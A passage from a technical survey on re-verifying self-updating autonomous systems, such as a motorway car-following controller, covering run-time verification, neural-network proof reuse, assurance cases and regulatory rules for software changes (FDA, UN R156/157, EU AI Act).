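Some vehicles cannot stop, so their designers use other fallbacks. Hobbs and colleagues describe aircraft that circle over a safe area and spacecraft that move into a safe orbit. A car on a motorway could have a series of fallbacks. It would first ease off the accelerator to widen the gap to the vehicle ahead, then leave the motorway or reach the hard shoulder. It would brake to a stop in its lane only if a collision ahead was otherwise likely. Each fallback needs its own safe set. Reaching the hard shoulder requires steering, lane detection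 and a view of the traffic behind, so it is much harder to verify than braking. According to Hobbs and colleagues, how best to design several recovery manoeuvres for one system is still a research question.

The formal guarantee does not reveal this problem if the safety property is too narrow. If the property requires only that the follower not hit the car ahead, an emergency stop satisfies it even if a lorry then hits the follower from behind. Adding "and no vehicle hits the follower" would make the property impossible to guarantee, because the follower cannot control a driver who is too close or inattentive. A more workable property would limit how hard the follower may brake unless it needs to brake harder to avoid the car ahead, and would forbid stopping in a live lane while a safer fallback is available.

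## Checking the changed system again during operation

When an update affects something the gate relies on, such as perception or the fallback, the alternative is to verify the new version itself. The time available may be days for a long-loop update, but is only a fraction of a second for a change between sensor frames.

### Deciding whether a new check is needed

Some changes leave the earlier evidence valid. Fisher, Collins and colleagues (2018), in *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems*, propose that an autonomous system should assess whether it is still within the limits under which a regulator approved it. They call this self-certification, but the system only detects that it has left the limits, or is about to, and acts to stop the problem getting worse. It does not approve itself again.

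One design gives the system a "self model", which describes its components and how each should behave, and a "safety model", which holds the limits and assumptions from the original approval. For example, a drone must send its flight status to its operator at least once a second. When its antenna is damaged, the drone updates its self model, and a monitor concludes that the drone can no longer meet the requirement. The drone's decision-making program then looks for a way to continue. If the antenna has lost only its ability to receive, the drone can still send its status. Otherwise, it may have to make an emergency landing.

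In the car, the safety model would include the 0.5-second limit on response time, and a measured response of 0.8 seconds would violate it. This check takes almost no time, but it works only for limits that someone has written down. Fisher and colleagues expect engineers to write these monitors by hand at first, because safety documents are long and informal. They present an architecture but no experiments. Self-certification can also show only that the old evidence no longer applies, so another method is needed to argue that the new version is safe.

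### Rechecking a probabilistic model

Quantitative verification at run time provides such an argument when a change affects how often something works or how long it takes. Engineers first build a Markov model, in which the system moves between states with given probabilities or rates. During operation, software updates these numbers from observations. A model checker then calculates which available configurations meet the requirements, and the system switches to the best of them.

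*Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues, 2017) presents a method called ENTRUST. Before deployment, engineers verify the controller that manages adaptation. During operation, the controller checks configurations and adds the results to the system's assurance case.

One test used a simulated underwater vehicle with three sensors. The vehicle could switch each sensor on or off and choose from 21 speeds, which gave 147 configurations with at least one sensor on. It had four requirements:

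- Take at least 20 sufficiently accurate measurements every 10 metres.
- Use no more than 120 joules on the sensors over that distance.
- Among the configurations that satisfy both limits, choose the one with the lowest combined cost in energy and time.
- Stop if the controller finds no suitable configuration within two seconds of a change.

In one scenario, the vehicle was moving at 2.8 m/s with sensors 2 and 3 on, each taking four measurements a second. Sensor 3 then slowed to one a second. The vehicle took about 3.6 seconds to travel 10 metres, so the two sensors could take 18 measurements over that distance, of which only 13 would have been accurate enough. The controller switched to sensors 1 and 2 and a speed of 3.2 m/s. Using all three sensors would have provided enough measurements but exceeded the energy limit.

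The other test used a prototype currency-trading system with six services, such as watching the market and placing orders. Each service had two possible suppliers, so there were 2⁶ = 64 configurations. A complete run had to succeed with a probability of at least 0.9 and take no more than five seconds. When the reliability of one market-watching supplier fell from 0.976 to 0.9, the controller switched to a more expensive one with a reliability of 0.995. If the controller found no suitable configuration within two seconds, the system placed no orders.

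On a laptop, checking every configuration took less than 1.5 seconds for the vehicle and less than 2 seconds for the trading system. Calinescu and colleagues found that the controllers made the right choice in every scenario tested, but the changes were simulated. For the vehicle, checking time grows exponentially with the number of sensors. Six sensors give 63 combinations to check, compared with 7 for three sensors, and the model of each combination is larger. The team considers this version of ENTRUST suitable for up to hundreds of configurations. In earlier work on a similar vehicle, storing recent results and checking likely configurations in advance often made the choice more than ten times faster.

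An underwater vehicle can stop and wait two seconds for an answer, but a car on a motorway cannot. The car could use this method to decide which sensors to rely on for the next few minutes, if it kept a safe gap during the calculation. The method would be too slow for deciding whether to brake.

The method also requires engineers to supply the structure of the model, the configurations and the requirements in advance, and only the model's numerical values change during operation. If a new planner behaves in a way that the model has no state for, the model checker still produces an answer, but for a system that lacks that behaviour.

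### Preparing a formula in advance

Engineers can do much of the calculation before the drive by deriving a formula that leaves the changeable numbers as variables. Suppose the braking computer sends each command up to three times, and the tries get through with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃. If the tries are independent, the probability that the command gets through is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃).

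The requirement in this example is 99 per cent.

| Reliability of each try | Command gets through | Requirement met? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 99.9% | yes |
| 0.7, 0.9, 0.9 | 99.7% | yes |
| 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 97.3% | no |

Evaluating the formula takes a few multiplications, so the car could do it in every control cycle. The rule for the required distance works the same way. For larger Markov models, software can derive the formulas, though they may become very long.

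The formula assumes that each try succeeds or fails independently. If electrical interference blocks either all three tries or none, a reliability of 0.7 per try gives a 70 per cent chance of success, rather than the 97.3 per cent calculated from the formula. The car also needs time to detect that the reliability has fallen. Suppose it raises an alarm when at least three of the last ten tries have failed. It would miss a fall from 0.9 to 0.7 in 38 per cent of samples of ten, and would raise a false alarm in 7 per cent of samples when nothing had changed. Collecting more tries makes both errors rarer but delays the answer, so gathering the evidence can take far longer than the verification.

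### Rechecking only the part that changed

Compositional verification divides the safety argument among components. Each component has a contract, and a proof shows that the system is safe if every component meets its contract. For example, the follower's contracts could allow 0.3 seconds for detection, 0.1 for the decision and 0.2 for the brakes, for a total of 0.6 of the 0.64 seconds available. After an update to the detector, engineers would only have to show that detection still takes no more than 0.3 seconds.

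This can go wrong in several ways:

- **The contract is stricter than necessary.** If detection takes 0.33 seconds, the total of 0.63 is still short enough, but the detector fails its check. Engineers then have to divide the time differently and recheck the argument for the whole system.
- **The contract leaves out an interaction.** The new detector might take 0.3 seconds but use so much of a shared processor that the decision takes 0.2 seconds instead of 0.1. The total is now 0.7 seconds. Nobody rechecks the decision software, because it has not changed.
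- **The contracts depend on each other in a circle.** The detector may be accurate only while the car moves smoothly, and the planner may move the car smoothly only while detection is accurate. One error can then make both components break their contracts.

Dividing the argument is not always worth the effort. Calinescu and colleagues decided against it for ENTRUST's controllers because almost all the checking time went on the parts specific to each application, so separating them from the reusable parts would have saved little and required extra assumptions. Fisher and colleagues, who also want systems to be verified again when a component changes, say it is difficult to link a component's specification to what the component contains. If the changed component is a neural network, making that link takes most of the effort.

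### Rechecking an updated neural network

A neural-network verifier tries to prove that every input in a given set leads to an acceptable output. Many networks consist largely of ReLU neurons, which output zero when their input is negative ("off") and otherwise pass it on unchanged ("on"). Once the verifier has fixed which neurons are on and which are off, the network is a linear calculation. However, 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰ on-off combinations, too many to check one by one. Verifiers therefore start with rough bounds on the output. If the bounds are inconclusive, the verifier picks a neuron and treats its on and off cases separately. The finished proof is a tree of such cases.

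Neural-network verification is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network. In the 2026 verification competition, tools ran on cloud machines, most of them with a graphics processor. The time limits for one set of problems could total six hours, enough for 100 problems at 3.6 minutes each. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, still describe neural-network verification as an open problem. They also discuss rounding, which matters because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. An output very close to a limit can be acceptable on one machine and not on another, so a proof about a car's network should allow for the arithmetic of the car's processor.

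If the old network has a proof, the verifier can reuse part of it. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) presents IVAN, a tool that takes the tree of splits from the old proof, removes those that helped little and uses the rest as a starting point for the updated network. The tests updated each network by rounding its weights to 16 or 8 bits. The table shows how many times faster IVAN was than verifying the updated network from scratch.

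| Network's task | Neurons | Speed-up, 16 bits | Speed-up, 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding aircraft collisions | 300 | 9.5 | 3.1 |
| Recognising digits, simple network | 512 | 4.43 | 2.02 |
| Recognising digits, convolutional network | 9,508 | 3.09 | 1.71 |
| Recognising objects in small photographs (three networks) | 4,852 to 6,756 | 1.87 to 3.21 | 1.25 to 1.78 |

In one difficult case, the time fell from 75.5 seconds to 1.7 because the tree shrank from 345 nodes to 28. Two other cases took more than 90 seconds even with IVAN, on a computer with 64 processor cores.

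In every network tested, the gain was smaller with 8-bit rounding, which changes the weights more. *Incremental Satisfiability Modulo Theory for Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2023) likewise reports that the size of the modification determines the gain. Removing neurons is harder to handle than rounding, according to *MUC-G4* (2025), because it changes the relationships between the remaining parts. A network that has learned from a week of driving in fog may differ from its previous version much more than a rounded copy does, so the speed-ups would probably be smaller for a self-evolving car.

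When an update changes only the last layer, a simple test can show that the old tree still works. Suppose the old proof leaves a margin m before the property fails, and the combined size of the signals entering the last layer never exceeds η. If the property's coefficients have size 1, the old tree remains sufficient as long as the total change in the weights is at most m/η. With a margin of 0.6 and η = 20, the weights can change by up to 0.03. The car could check this with one division, but the test does not cover changes to earlier layers.

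Two other kinds of reuse have narrower benefits. One uses templates, which are ranges of values partway through a network that a verifier has already shown to lead to acceptable outputs. If a new problem produces values inside a template, the verifier can skip the remaining layers. Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026) studied this method in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*. Suppose a network has seven layers that each take the same work to verify, with a template after the third. If half the problems match the template, the verifier saves 29 per cent of the work. If only a tenth match, it saves 6 per cent, so there is no net saving if creating and searching the templates adds 10 per cent. In tests on networks with seven layers of 200 neurons, the match rate varied widely with the training method. A tool that avoids templates when they are unlikely to help was only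 1.13 times as fast, on average, as earlier template methods.

*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that stores combinations of neuron states a verifier has found to be impossible and reuses them in later checks. This made later checks up to 1.9 times as fast, but the proof that the reuse is sound requires the same network and a query at least as strict as the earlier one. A car could use the method after narrowing its operational design domain, for example by lowering its top speed. The proof does not cover weight updates, which may make a stored combination possible.

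A more promising approach for small updates is to compare the two versions directly. If each version's estimate of the gap could be anywhere from 0 to 100 metres, subtracting these ranges shows only that the estimates differ by at most 100 metres. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) describes a technique that instead tracks the difference through both networks, layer by layer. For identical networks, it gives a difference of exactly zero. If engineers have proved that the old estimate is within 1 metre of the true gap, and that the new estimate is always within 0.5 metres of the old one, the new version meets a contract that allows an error of 2 metres.

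All these methods need a precise property to check. The aircraft network takes a few numbers as input, such as distance and angle, so engineers can state what it should do over a range of situations. Nobody can write a formula that describes every image containing a braking lorry. Engineers who verify image networks therefore usually show that small changes to particular images do not alter the network's output. Even a complete proof of this kind would not rule out an update that makes the car miss a lorry in low sun.

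### Certifying a range of updates in advance

Checking after every update is too slow for a network that changes between frames. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) instead presents a way to calculate a range for each weight before any update. Every network whose weights all stay within their ranges meets a chosen specification. If the range for one weight is 0.48 to 0.53 and learning would move it to 0.56, the system sets it to 0.53. This works with any learning method and any new data.

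To certify the ranges, the method calculates the lowest and highest value each neuron could have. If a neuron multiplies an input of 2 by that weight, its output lies between 0.96 and 1.06. The next layer uses this interval as its input, and so on to the network's output. For each test example, the calculation takes at most four times as long as running the network normally. Finding large ranges takes longer because the method repeats the calculation many times as it adjusts them.

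The guarantee concerns average performance, such as accuracy over a range of scenes, so an update could still lose a rare ability. It also depends on a finite sample. With 10,000 independent test scenes, a guarantee with 95 per cent confidence has to allow for an error of about 1.2 percentage points. The intervals also widen from layer to layer, so the early layers of a deep network may have almost no freedom to change. In an experiment with an 18-layer image network, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues updated only the last layer after the initial training.

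*SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) obtains a stronger guarantee by listing every state in which some action is unsafe. It finds ranges of weights for which the network chooses a safe action in every listed state, by requiring the safe actions together to have a large enough share of the total probability. For example, if three safe actions together have more than three quarters of the probability, at least one of them has more than a quarter and any unsafe action has less, so the most probable action must be safe.

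They tested this on small grid worlds. In one, a program learned to cross a frozen lake without falling into holes, then retrained on a lake with the holes in different places. The table shows its performance over ten training runs.

| Retraining method | Critical states on the old lake with a safe action | Safe crossings of the old lake | Success on the new lake |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 88% | 10% | 100% |
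| Penalty for changing important weights | 94% | 60% | 100% |
| Certified ranges | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The certificate covers only the old lake, so the perfect result on the new one was observed but not guaranteed. A car with the same protection could learn to drive in fog without losing its certified behaviour in clear weather, but it would have no certificate for fog. Listing the states is also much harder for a car. Dividing four quantities, such as the gap, the two speeds and the road's grip, into 100 steps each gives 100 million states, and the proof would still have to cover the values between the steps.

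### Making the producer supply the proof

Finding a proof is often much harder than checking one. George Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) uses this difference to let one computer safely run code from another that it does not trust:

1. The receiver publishes a safety policy, for example that a program may use only its own memory.
2. The producer sends the program together with a proof that it obeys the policy.
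3. The receiver works out from the program a formula that is true only if the program obeys the policy.
4. A small checker confirms that the proof establishes this formula.

If somebody alters the program in transit, the proof will normally no longer be valid for it. If the proof is still valid, the altered program also obeys the policy. The receiver has to trust its own checker and rules, but not the producer.

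For example, suppose a car's manufacturer has verified that, in the new version, detection and decision together take at most 0.45 seconds, decision and braking at most 0.35, and detection and braking at most 0.4. Adding the three limits and halving the sum proves that the total response takes at most 0.6 seconds, because each stage is counted twice. Somebody had to find this combination, but the car only has to check the arithmetic. Large proofs contain many such steps, and each can be checked just as mechanically.

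The receiver will reject a safe update if it arrives without a valid proof. Rice's theorem implies that any checker that never approves an unsafe program must also fail to approve some safe ones. The proof's conclusion applies to the car only while the proof's assumptions hold.

The effort of writing proofs used to be a strong objection to this approach, but AI has made that objection much weaker. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes programs and proofs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, and repairs them until the verifier accepts them. It completed 725 of the 782 tasks (92.7 per cent) in a standard test, 6.5 percentage points better than the previous best. A failure to produce an accepted proof delays an update but doesn't make the car less safe.

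Breen and colleagues also found that the verifier and ordinary tests measure different things. For instance, a program may satisfy a specification that leaves out a time limit and still be too slow for a car. Engineers therefore have to check the specification even if AI writes everything else.

Tools of this kind also differ from Necula's design in what the receiver must trust. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) explains that in Verus, a verifier for Rust, the specifications do not appear in the compiled program. This avoids slowing the program down, but the proof is then about the source code, so the car must also trust the compiler, whereas Necula's receiver checks the machine code it will run. Dafny's verifier also has to search for parts of the proof, which makes it better suited to a data centre than to a moving car.

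### Chips that verify their own changes

Drechsler, Le and Soeken (2014), in *Self-Verification as the Key Technology for Next Generation Electronic Systems*, propose putting the producer and the checker on one chip. The chip starts with a small, fully verified core and some reconfigurable circuits. A monitor looks for repeated patterns, an analyser suggests a new function, a synthesiser builds it from the spare circuits, and a verifier checks it before use. In their example, a processor often multiplies two numbers and then shifts the result by five binary places. The chip builds a single instruction for both steps and proves that it always gives the same result as the original two instructions.

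In a simulated experiment, Drechsler and colleagues verified an 8-bit adder, a circuit that adds two numbers between 0 and 255. Trying every input took 247 million processor instructions. A symbolic method, which treats many inputs at once, took 14.5 million. Combining the two, with each handling half the bits, took 12.6 million, or about an eighth of a second on a processor that executes 100 million instructions a second. Real processors commonly work with 32 or 64 bits, and a 32-bit adder has about 18 billion billion pairs of inputs. The symbolic method works well for larger adders, but its data structures grow exponentially for multiplication, the operation in the paper's example.

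This kind of check works for improvements that must not change the result, because the old circuit is an exact specification. A planner update that should make the car brake earlier has no such specification.

Drechsler and colleagues also suggest a way to use a component before its verification is complete. At first, the chip checks the required properties for every input and runs an exception routine if they fail. Meanwhile, it tries to prove the properties for the kinds of input that occur in use. Once it succeeds, it can skip the check for those inputs, which makes the component faster. A car could similarly keep a strict gate on a new version until the proof is finished. The paper outlines this idea but does not test it.

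### Calculating everywhere the car could go

Online reachability analysis checks only what a new version plans to do next, so it does not require a proof about everything the version might do. It starts with a model of the vehicle's motion. In *Efficient Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles with Neural Network Operator* (2025), the state after a short time Δt is x + f(x, u)Δt, where x is the current state, u is the control command and f describes how the vehicle moves. Because sensors are inexact and other drivers are unpredictable, the analysis replaces the single state and command with sets of possible ones. A plan passes if the vehicle cannot reach any place that another vehicle could occupy at the same time.

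Suppose both cars are driving at 30 m/s and the measured gap is 45 metres, accurate to within 1 metre. The follower plans to hold its speed, but its actual acceleration may be up to 0.5 m/s² in either direction. The car ahead may hold its speed or brake at up to 8 m/s².

| Time from now | Smallest possible gap | Largest possible gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 44.0 m | 46.0 m |
| 1 s | 39.8 m | 46.3 m |
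| 2 s | 27.0 m | 47.0 m |

The plan is unsafe even though no collision is possible within two seconds. In the worst case, at the end of those two seconds the follower would be driving at 31 m/s, 27 metres behind a car at 14 m/s, and could not stop in time even if it braked immediately at 6 m/s².

The analysis must therefore also show that the car can afterwards reach a state that remains safe indefinitely. *SanDRA* (2025) uses a large language model to choose a car's manoeuvres and calculates, in parallel, a fail-safe plan that ends in such a state. The car then has to commit to only a short part of its plan at a time.

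The method's speed depends on how it represents reachable sets. *Online, Reachability-Aware, Sampling-Based Motion Planning* (2026) uses intervals, as in the table, to calculate the reachable set for every plan that its planner samples. Intervals are fast to calculate but often include combinations of values that cannot occur together, so the planner may reject safe plans. The sets also widen as the method calculates further ahead.

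Like Auto GCAS, the car can use its current capabilities in each new calculation, but it also needs realistic assumptions about the limits of other drivers' behaviour. SanDRA's predictions cover legally permitted behaviour, so they may not include a driver who crosses a solid line.

### Which checks fit into a drive

A driving system may have a control cycle of 50 to 100 milliseconds. A check that takes longer can still run during a drive if the old version or the fallback can control the car safely in the meantime.

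| Method | What must exist beforehand | Where it could run |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing measurements with approved limits | Written limits | In every control cycle |
| Evaluating a formula | The formula and reliable estimates of its variables | In every control cycle |
| Reachability analysis | A vehicle model and limits on other drivers | In every planning cycle, with simple enough sets |
| Keeping weights within certified ranges | The ranges | Between frames; finding the ranges needs the cloud |
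| Checking a supplied proof | A safety policy and the proof | During the drive for short proofs, otherwise while parked |
| ENTRUST | A Markov model and a list of configurations | During the drive, for choices that can wait two seconds |
| Self-verifying hardware | A verified core and an exact specification | While parked |
| Full recheck of a neural network | A precise property, ideally with an old proof | In the cloud, or while parked for small networks |

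A parked car has hours rather than milliseconds to run checks, but its computer is smaller than a research machine. A check that takes 90 seconds on 64 cores would take about 12 minutes on eight similar cores, if speed scales with the number of cores. About 40 such checks might then fit in one night, but a serious test of a perception network could involve thousands.

For long-loop updates, the manufacturer can do the computationally demanding verification once in the cloud and send the proof to every car. Each car then only has to confirm that the proof's assumptions match its own brakes, tyres and processor. Short-loop learning loses this advantage because each car ends up with a different network. A fleet of 10,000 cars would need 10,000 separate checks after each round of learning.

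The hardest case is a perception network that changes during a drive to cope with fog. A full recheck would finish too late, and certified ranges protect only what the network could already do, not what it has just learned. Until a check is complete, the car could run the updated network alongside the old one and use the updated network's output only to increase the gap or reduce speed, as with the learned collision predictor.

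## Assurance cases and rules for approving changes

A car's overnight checks produce separate results, such as a proof of the distance rule, timing measurements and simulated drives. Somebody has to decide whether these results together justify letting the new version drive. Engineers set out the reasoning for that decision in an assurance case, a structured argument that Waymo calls a safety case. Regulators decide how much of the argument they want to see again after a change.

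### How engineers build an assurance case

An assurance case starts with a broad claim, such as "the follower will not hit the car ahead on a dry motorway", and breaks it down until evidence can support each part directly. Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, use a method called Assurance 2.0, which allows five kinds of step. In the motorway example they could look like this:

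- **Concretion** makes a claim specific. "The car keeps a safe distance" becomes "the gap is at least 39.1 metres when both cars drive at 30 m/s".
- **Decomposition** splits a claim into simpler ones about response time, braking and the measurement of the gap.
- **Substitution** replaces a claim with an equivalent one that is easier to check. "The car brakes steadily at 6 m/s² or more" becomes "the car stops within 75 metres from 30 m/s", which engineers can measure on a test track.
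- **Calculation** derives the 39.1 metres from the other numbers.
- **Evidence incorporation** attaches a test result or proof to the claim it supports.

Engineers also record "defeaters", which are reasons why the argument might be wrong. For example, the brakes may have been cool during the track tests and may be weaker after a long descent. Engineers must either answer each defeater or openly accept it as a remaining risk. This makes it harder to collect only favourable evidence, though Chen and colleagues say confirmation bias is still a problem in practice.

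An assurance case for a changing system also has to record what each piece of evidence depends on.

| Claim | Evidence | What would break the link |
|---|---|---|
| The follower responds within 0.5 s | Timing measurements of version 12 | An update that could slow the computer |
| It brakes at 6 m/s² or more | Track tests on a dry road | Rain or worn tyres |
| The car ahead brakes at no more than 8 m/s² | Published braking data | A car with stronger brakes |
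| The radar measures the gap accurately | Radar tests | New radar software or a bent mounting |
| A gap of 39.1 m is enough | A proof | A failure of the first three claims |

Suppose an update slows the response to 0.8 seconds. The first claim is now false, so engineers must replace it and repeat the calculation, which gives 51.6 metres. The track and radar tests remain valid if the update cannot affect the brakes or the radar. Without a record of these links, the engineers would have to review the whole case or guess which parts the update affects.

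### Keeping the case current

Traditional assurance cases assume that the system and the evidence are fairly stable and that people manage the changes. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026), a paper on AI agents, argues that autonomous systems put all three in doubt and may change too quickly for people to maintain an assurance case by hand.

*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, published in November 2025, proposes automating part of this work. Each claim carries labels that software can read. They can include the condition a monitor should check, the lowest acceptable confidence in the claim and the estimated cost of renewing its evidence. The process has four steps:

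1. A monitor detects that an assumption has failed, or that confidence in a claim has fallen below its threshold, and the software marks the claim as reopened.
2. After an update or a persistent alarm, an impact analysis classifies the affected claims as valid, invalid or uncertain.
3. Engineers decide which evidence to renew first, based on its cost and how much safety depends on it. They choose a new proof, a simulation or a manual review for each claim.
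4. If the new evidence is good enough, they close the claim again and give it a new version number.

The case study is a wheeled robot that measures radiation at four points in a nuclear store. A "safety wrapper" between the robot's navigation software and its motors slows the robot above one radiation threshold and, above a higher one, stops it until people retrieve it. One model checker confirmed that the modelled wrapper never gets stuck and always reacts the same way to the same events. A second model checker calculates probabilities, such as the chance that the robot completes its patrol without entering a forbidden zone. When an engineer saves a changed list of these probabilistic properties, a plug-in reruns the second model checker and rewrites the corresponding part of the assurance case.

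This saves clerical work and avoids copying errors, but it covers only the design stage. The researchers leave the monitors, the reopening of claims and the impact analysis to future work. They added the labels by hand. The plug-in reacts to a saved file, so it would not detect that the real robot had started behaving differently from its model. The proofs establish that the robot stops when radiation is critical, but stopping may be the wrong response if the robot is beside the source.

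ENTRUST, the method tested on a simulated underwater vehicle, does update its assurance case during operation, but only for configurations that engineers listed beforehand.

The October 2026 research agenda *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* proposes a broader goal for this work. A system should have an "assurance state", a current account of which safety claims hold, on what evidence and under which assumptions. People should be able to inspect this state, and engineers should maintain it while the system is in service and re-establish it if it is broken. Evidence from operation could strengthen, weaken or invalidate a claim.

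The agenda also distinguishes changes by how far their effects spread. A component that still meets its contract may need only a local check, but an update that changes the meaning of data passed between components can invalidate several claims that depend on those data. For example, if a perception network starts reporting the gap from the windscreen instead of the bumper, both the planner and the distance monitor may be wrong, although neither has changed. According to the agenda, rules for deciding how far a change spreads are essential but still need to be developed.

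The two proposals differ on how to express confidence. The 2025 framework gives each claim a numerical score, with 0.95 as an example threshold, whereas the agenda warns against combining proofs, statistics and field observations into a single number. The warning seems right. A score of 0.97 for the braking claim could come from a proof that assumes a dry road or from thousands of tests in mixed weather. In rain, the proof no longer applies, but the tests may still be good evidence. Separate scores can also mislead. If ten claims each have a score of 0.96 and the overall claim needs all ten, confidence in the overall claim could be as low as 0.60. A threshold is still useful as an alarm, provided the engineers who respond to it can see the evidence behind the score.

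### Choosing which tests to repeat

Renewing evidence often means repeating tests, and a manufacturer with many vehicle models may not have time to repeat them all. In *Safety Analysis of CPSs Over-the-air Updates*, Bombarda, Carminati and colleagues (2026) present CRISP, a method for choosing which tests to repeat. They simulated seven vehicles, from a city car to a pickup truck, in up to 22 driving scenarios. They ran 133 tests of adaptive cruise control, which keeps a distance from the vehicle ahead, and 91 of lane keeping. All 224 passed before the updates.

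CRISP decides which tests to repeat based on the margin by which each test passed. If the requirement is a gap of more than 20 metres and the smallest gap during the test was 25 metres, the margin is 5 metres. For each scenario, CRISP compares the margins of the seven vehicles. If the largest and smallest differ by no more than a chosen threshold, it repeats only the test with the smallest margin and assumes the other vehicles would give the same result. Otherwise, it repeats the test for every vehicle.

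The researchers then tried five updates that made the software worse. The table shows the results at the highest threshold, where CRISP runs one test per scenario. A failing test counts as found if CRISP ran it or if the test chosen to represent it failed.

| Update | Tests that now fail | Failing tests missed | Testing time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control can use only 10% of its braking force | 46 of 133 | 7 | 26% |
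| Cruise control keeps 10 m instead of 20 m and brakes less hard | 23 of 133 | 1 | 26% |
| Lane keeping can use only 10% of its steering | 33 of 91 | 6 | 30% |
| Lane keeping plans 7 steps ahead instead of 30 | 25 of 91 | 17 | 30% |
| Lane keeping receives a tenth of the true road curvature | 7 of 91 | 0 | 30% |

With a lower threshold, CRISP found every failing test for both cruise-control updates and still saved time. Bombarda and colleagues found no threshold that worked as well for lane keeping, where the vehicles differed more from one another.

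Even the worst result, which missed 17 of 25 failures, would have stopped the release, because the other eight were enough to show that something was wrong. But the updates tested were crude and made 8 to 36 per cent of the relevant tests fail. An update that causes one rare failure in one type of vehicle is a greater danger, and this experiment provides little evidence about whether CRISP would find it.

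CRISP can also run all the tests, starting with those that had the smallest margins. On average it found the first failure after 3 tests, compared with about 5 in random order. An older method that looks for sudden jumps in the signals needed 1.6, although CRISP was better on average at finding the whole set of failures early. For the update that shortened the following distance, CRISP took nine tests to find the first failure, compared with about three in random order.

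Margins measured before an update are a poor guide to safety afterwards if the update affects some situations more than others. Suppose the follower passes a test at 10 m/s with 5 metres to spare and another at 30 m/s with 8 metres to spare. An update that delays braking by 0.3 seconds uses up 3 metres of the first margin and 9 metres of the second, so the follower now fails the second test, even though it had the larger margin. The margins also depend on having the right requirement. A fixed minimum gap of 20 metres would pass a follower 25 metres behind another car at 30 m/s, when it needs a gap of 39.1 metres.

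### Medical devices: approving a range of changes in advance

In the United States, a significant change to a medical device normally needs a new review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Since December 2022, section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has allowed manufacturers to submit a predetermined change control plan with a device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can later make the changes it describes without another submission.

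The FDA's guidance for devices that use AI asks for three parts:

- **A description of the modifications.** It lists the planned changes and states whether they will happen automatically, and whether every device will receive the same change or each will adapt to its own hospital or patients.
- **A modification protocol.** It explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and deliver the update. It includes the acceptance criteria, and a change that fails them must not go ahead.
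- **An impact assessment.** It compares the changed device with the unchanged one and weighs the benefits and risks of each change, as well as the combined effect of all of them.

The law also requires the device to be safe and effective without any of the planned changes, so a manufacturer cannot sell an inadequate device on the promise of improving it. Another rule limits bio-creep, the build-up of small losses over many approvals. Manufacturers often get clearance by showing that a new device is equivalent to an older one, and they may compare it only with the version of the older device that existed before any changes under a plan.

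Caption Guidance, which the FDA authorised in February 2020, was an early example of a product with a plan for future modifications. Its manufacturer included the plan almost three years before Congress wrote such plans into law. The software helps medical staff who are not ultrasound specialists take images of the heart by guiding how they move the probe. Approving changes in advance is relatively easy for this product because its task is narrow, experts can judge the images, and the manufacturer can test a new version before any patient depends on it.

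A similar plan for the follower could permit retraining the prediction model, but require tests on a fixed set of motorway recordings and limit the response time to 0.5 seconds. The plan would suit the long loop better than the short one, because a model that adjusts its weights between sensor frames could follow it only if the car could run the required tests between frames.

### UN rules for vehicle software

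Countries that apply UN vehicle regulations approve a type of vehicle before its manufacturer may sell it. UN Regulation 156, in force since January 2021, covers later changes to the software. The manufacturer needs a certificate, valid for up to three years, for its software update management system, the procedures it uses to prepare, check and record updates. It must assess whether each update affects a system that an authority has approved, any other system needed for safe driving, or the functions the vehicle had when it was approved. If an update affects an approval, the manufacturer may need an extension or a new approval before releasing the update.

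The regulation also covers what happens in the vehicle:

- The manufacturer must protect updates against tampering.
- The vehicle must have enough power to finish the update and, if necessary, to recover from a failed one.
- If an update fails or stops halfway, the vehicle must restore the previous version or enter a safe state.
- If installing the update while driving could be unsafe, the vehicle must prevent driving until the installation is complete.
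- The manufacturer must tell the user about the update beforehand and report whether it succeeded.

These rules deal well with the danger of losing the brakes during an update. They do not limit the total risk from many updates, and they suit changes from the manufacturer better than changes a car makes itself. The regulation defines an update as a "package" used to upgrade software to a new version. A weight adjustment calculated inside the car involves no package, so it is doubtful whether the regulation covers it.

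UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, sets requirements for automated lane keeping, the approved function closest to the motorway example. It originally allowed speeds of up to 60 km/h, and amendments in force since January 2023 allow up to 130 km/h. Some of its rules apply to the car's behaviour regardless of the software. For example, a car travelling at 60 km/h must stay at least 26.7 metres behind the vehicle ahead. With the braking limits used earlier, the follower would need 17.2 metres with a response time of 0.5 seconds and 24.4 metres with 0.8 seconds, so the legal distance would be safe for both versions. UN rules for a wider range of automated driving systems were still proposals in April 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *After-deployment continuous assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

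### The EU AI Act and foreseen changes

The EU's AI Act requires a conformity assessment, a check against the law's requirements, before a high-risk AI system goes on the market. Under Article 43(4), a "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. The Act defines this as either a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance, or a change to the purpose for which the system was assessed.

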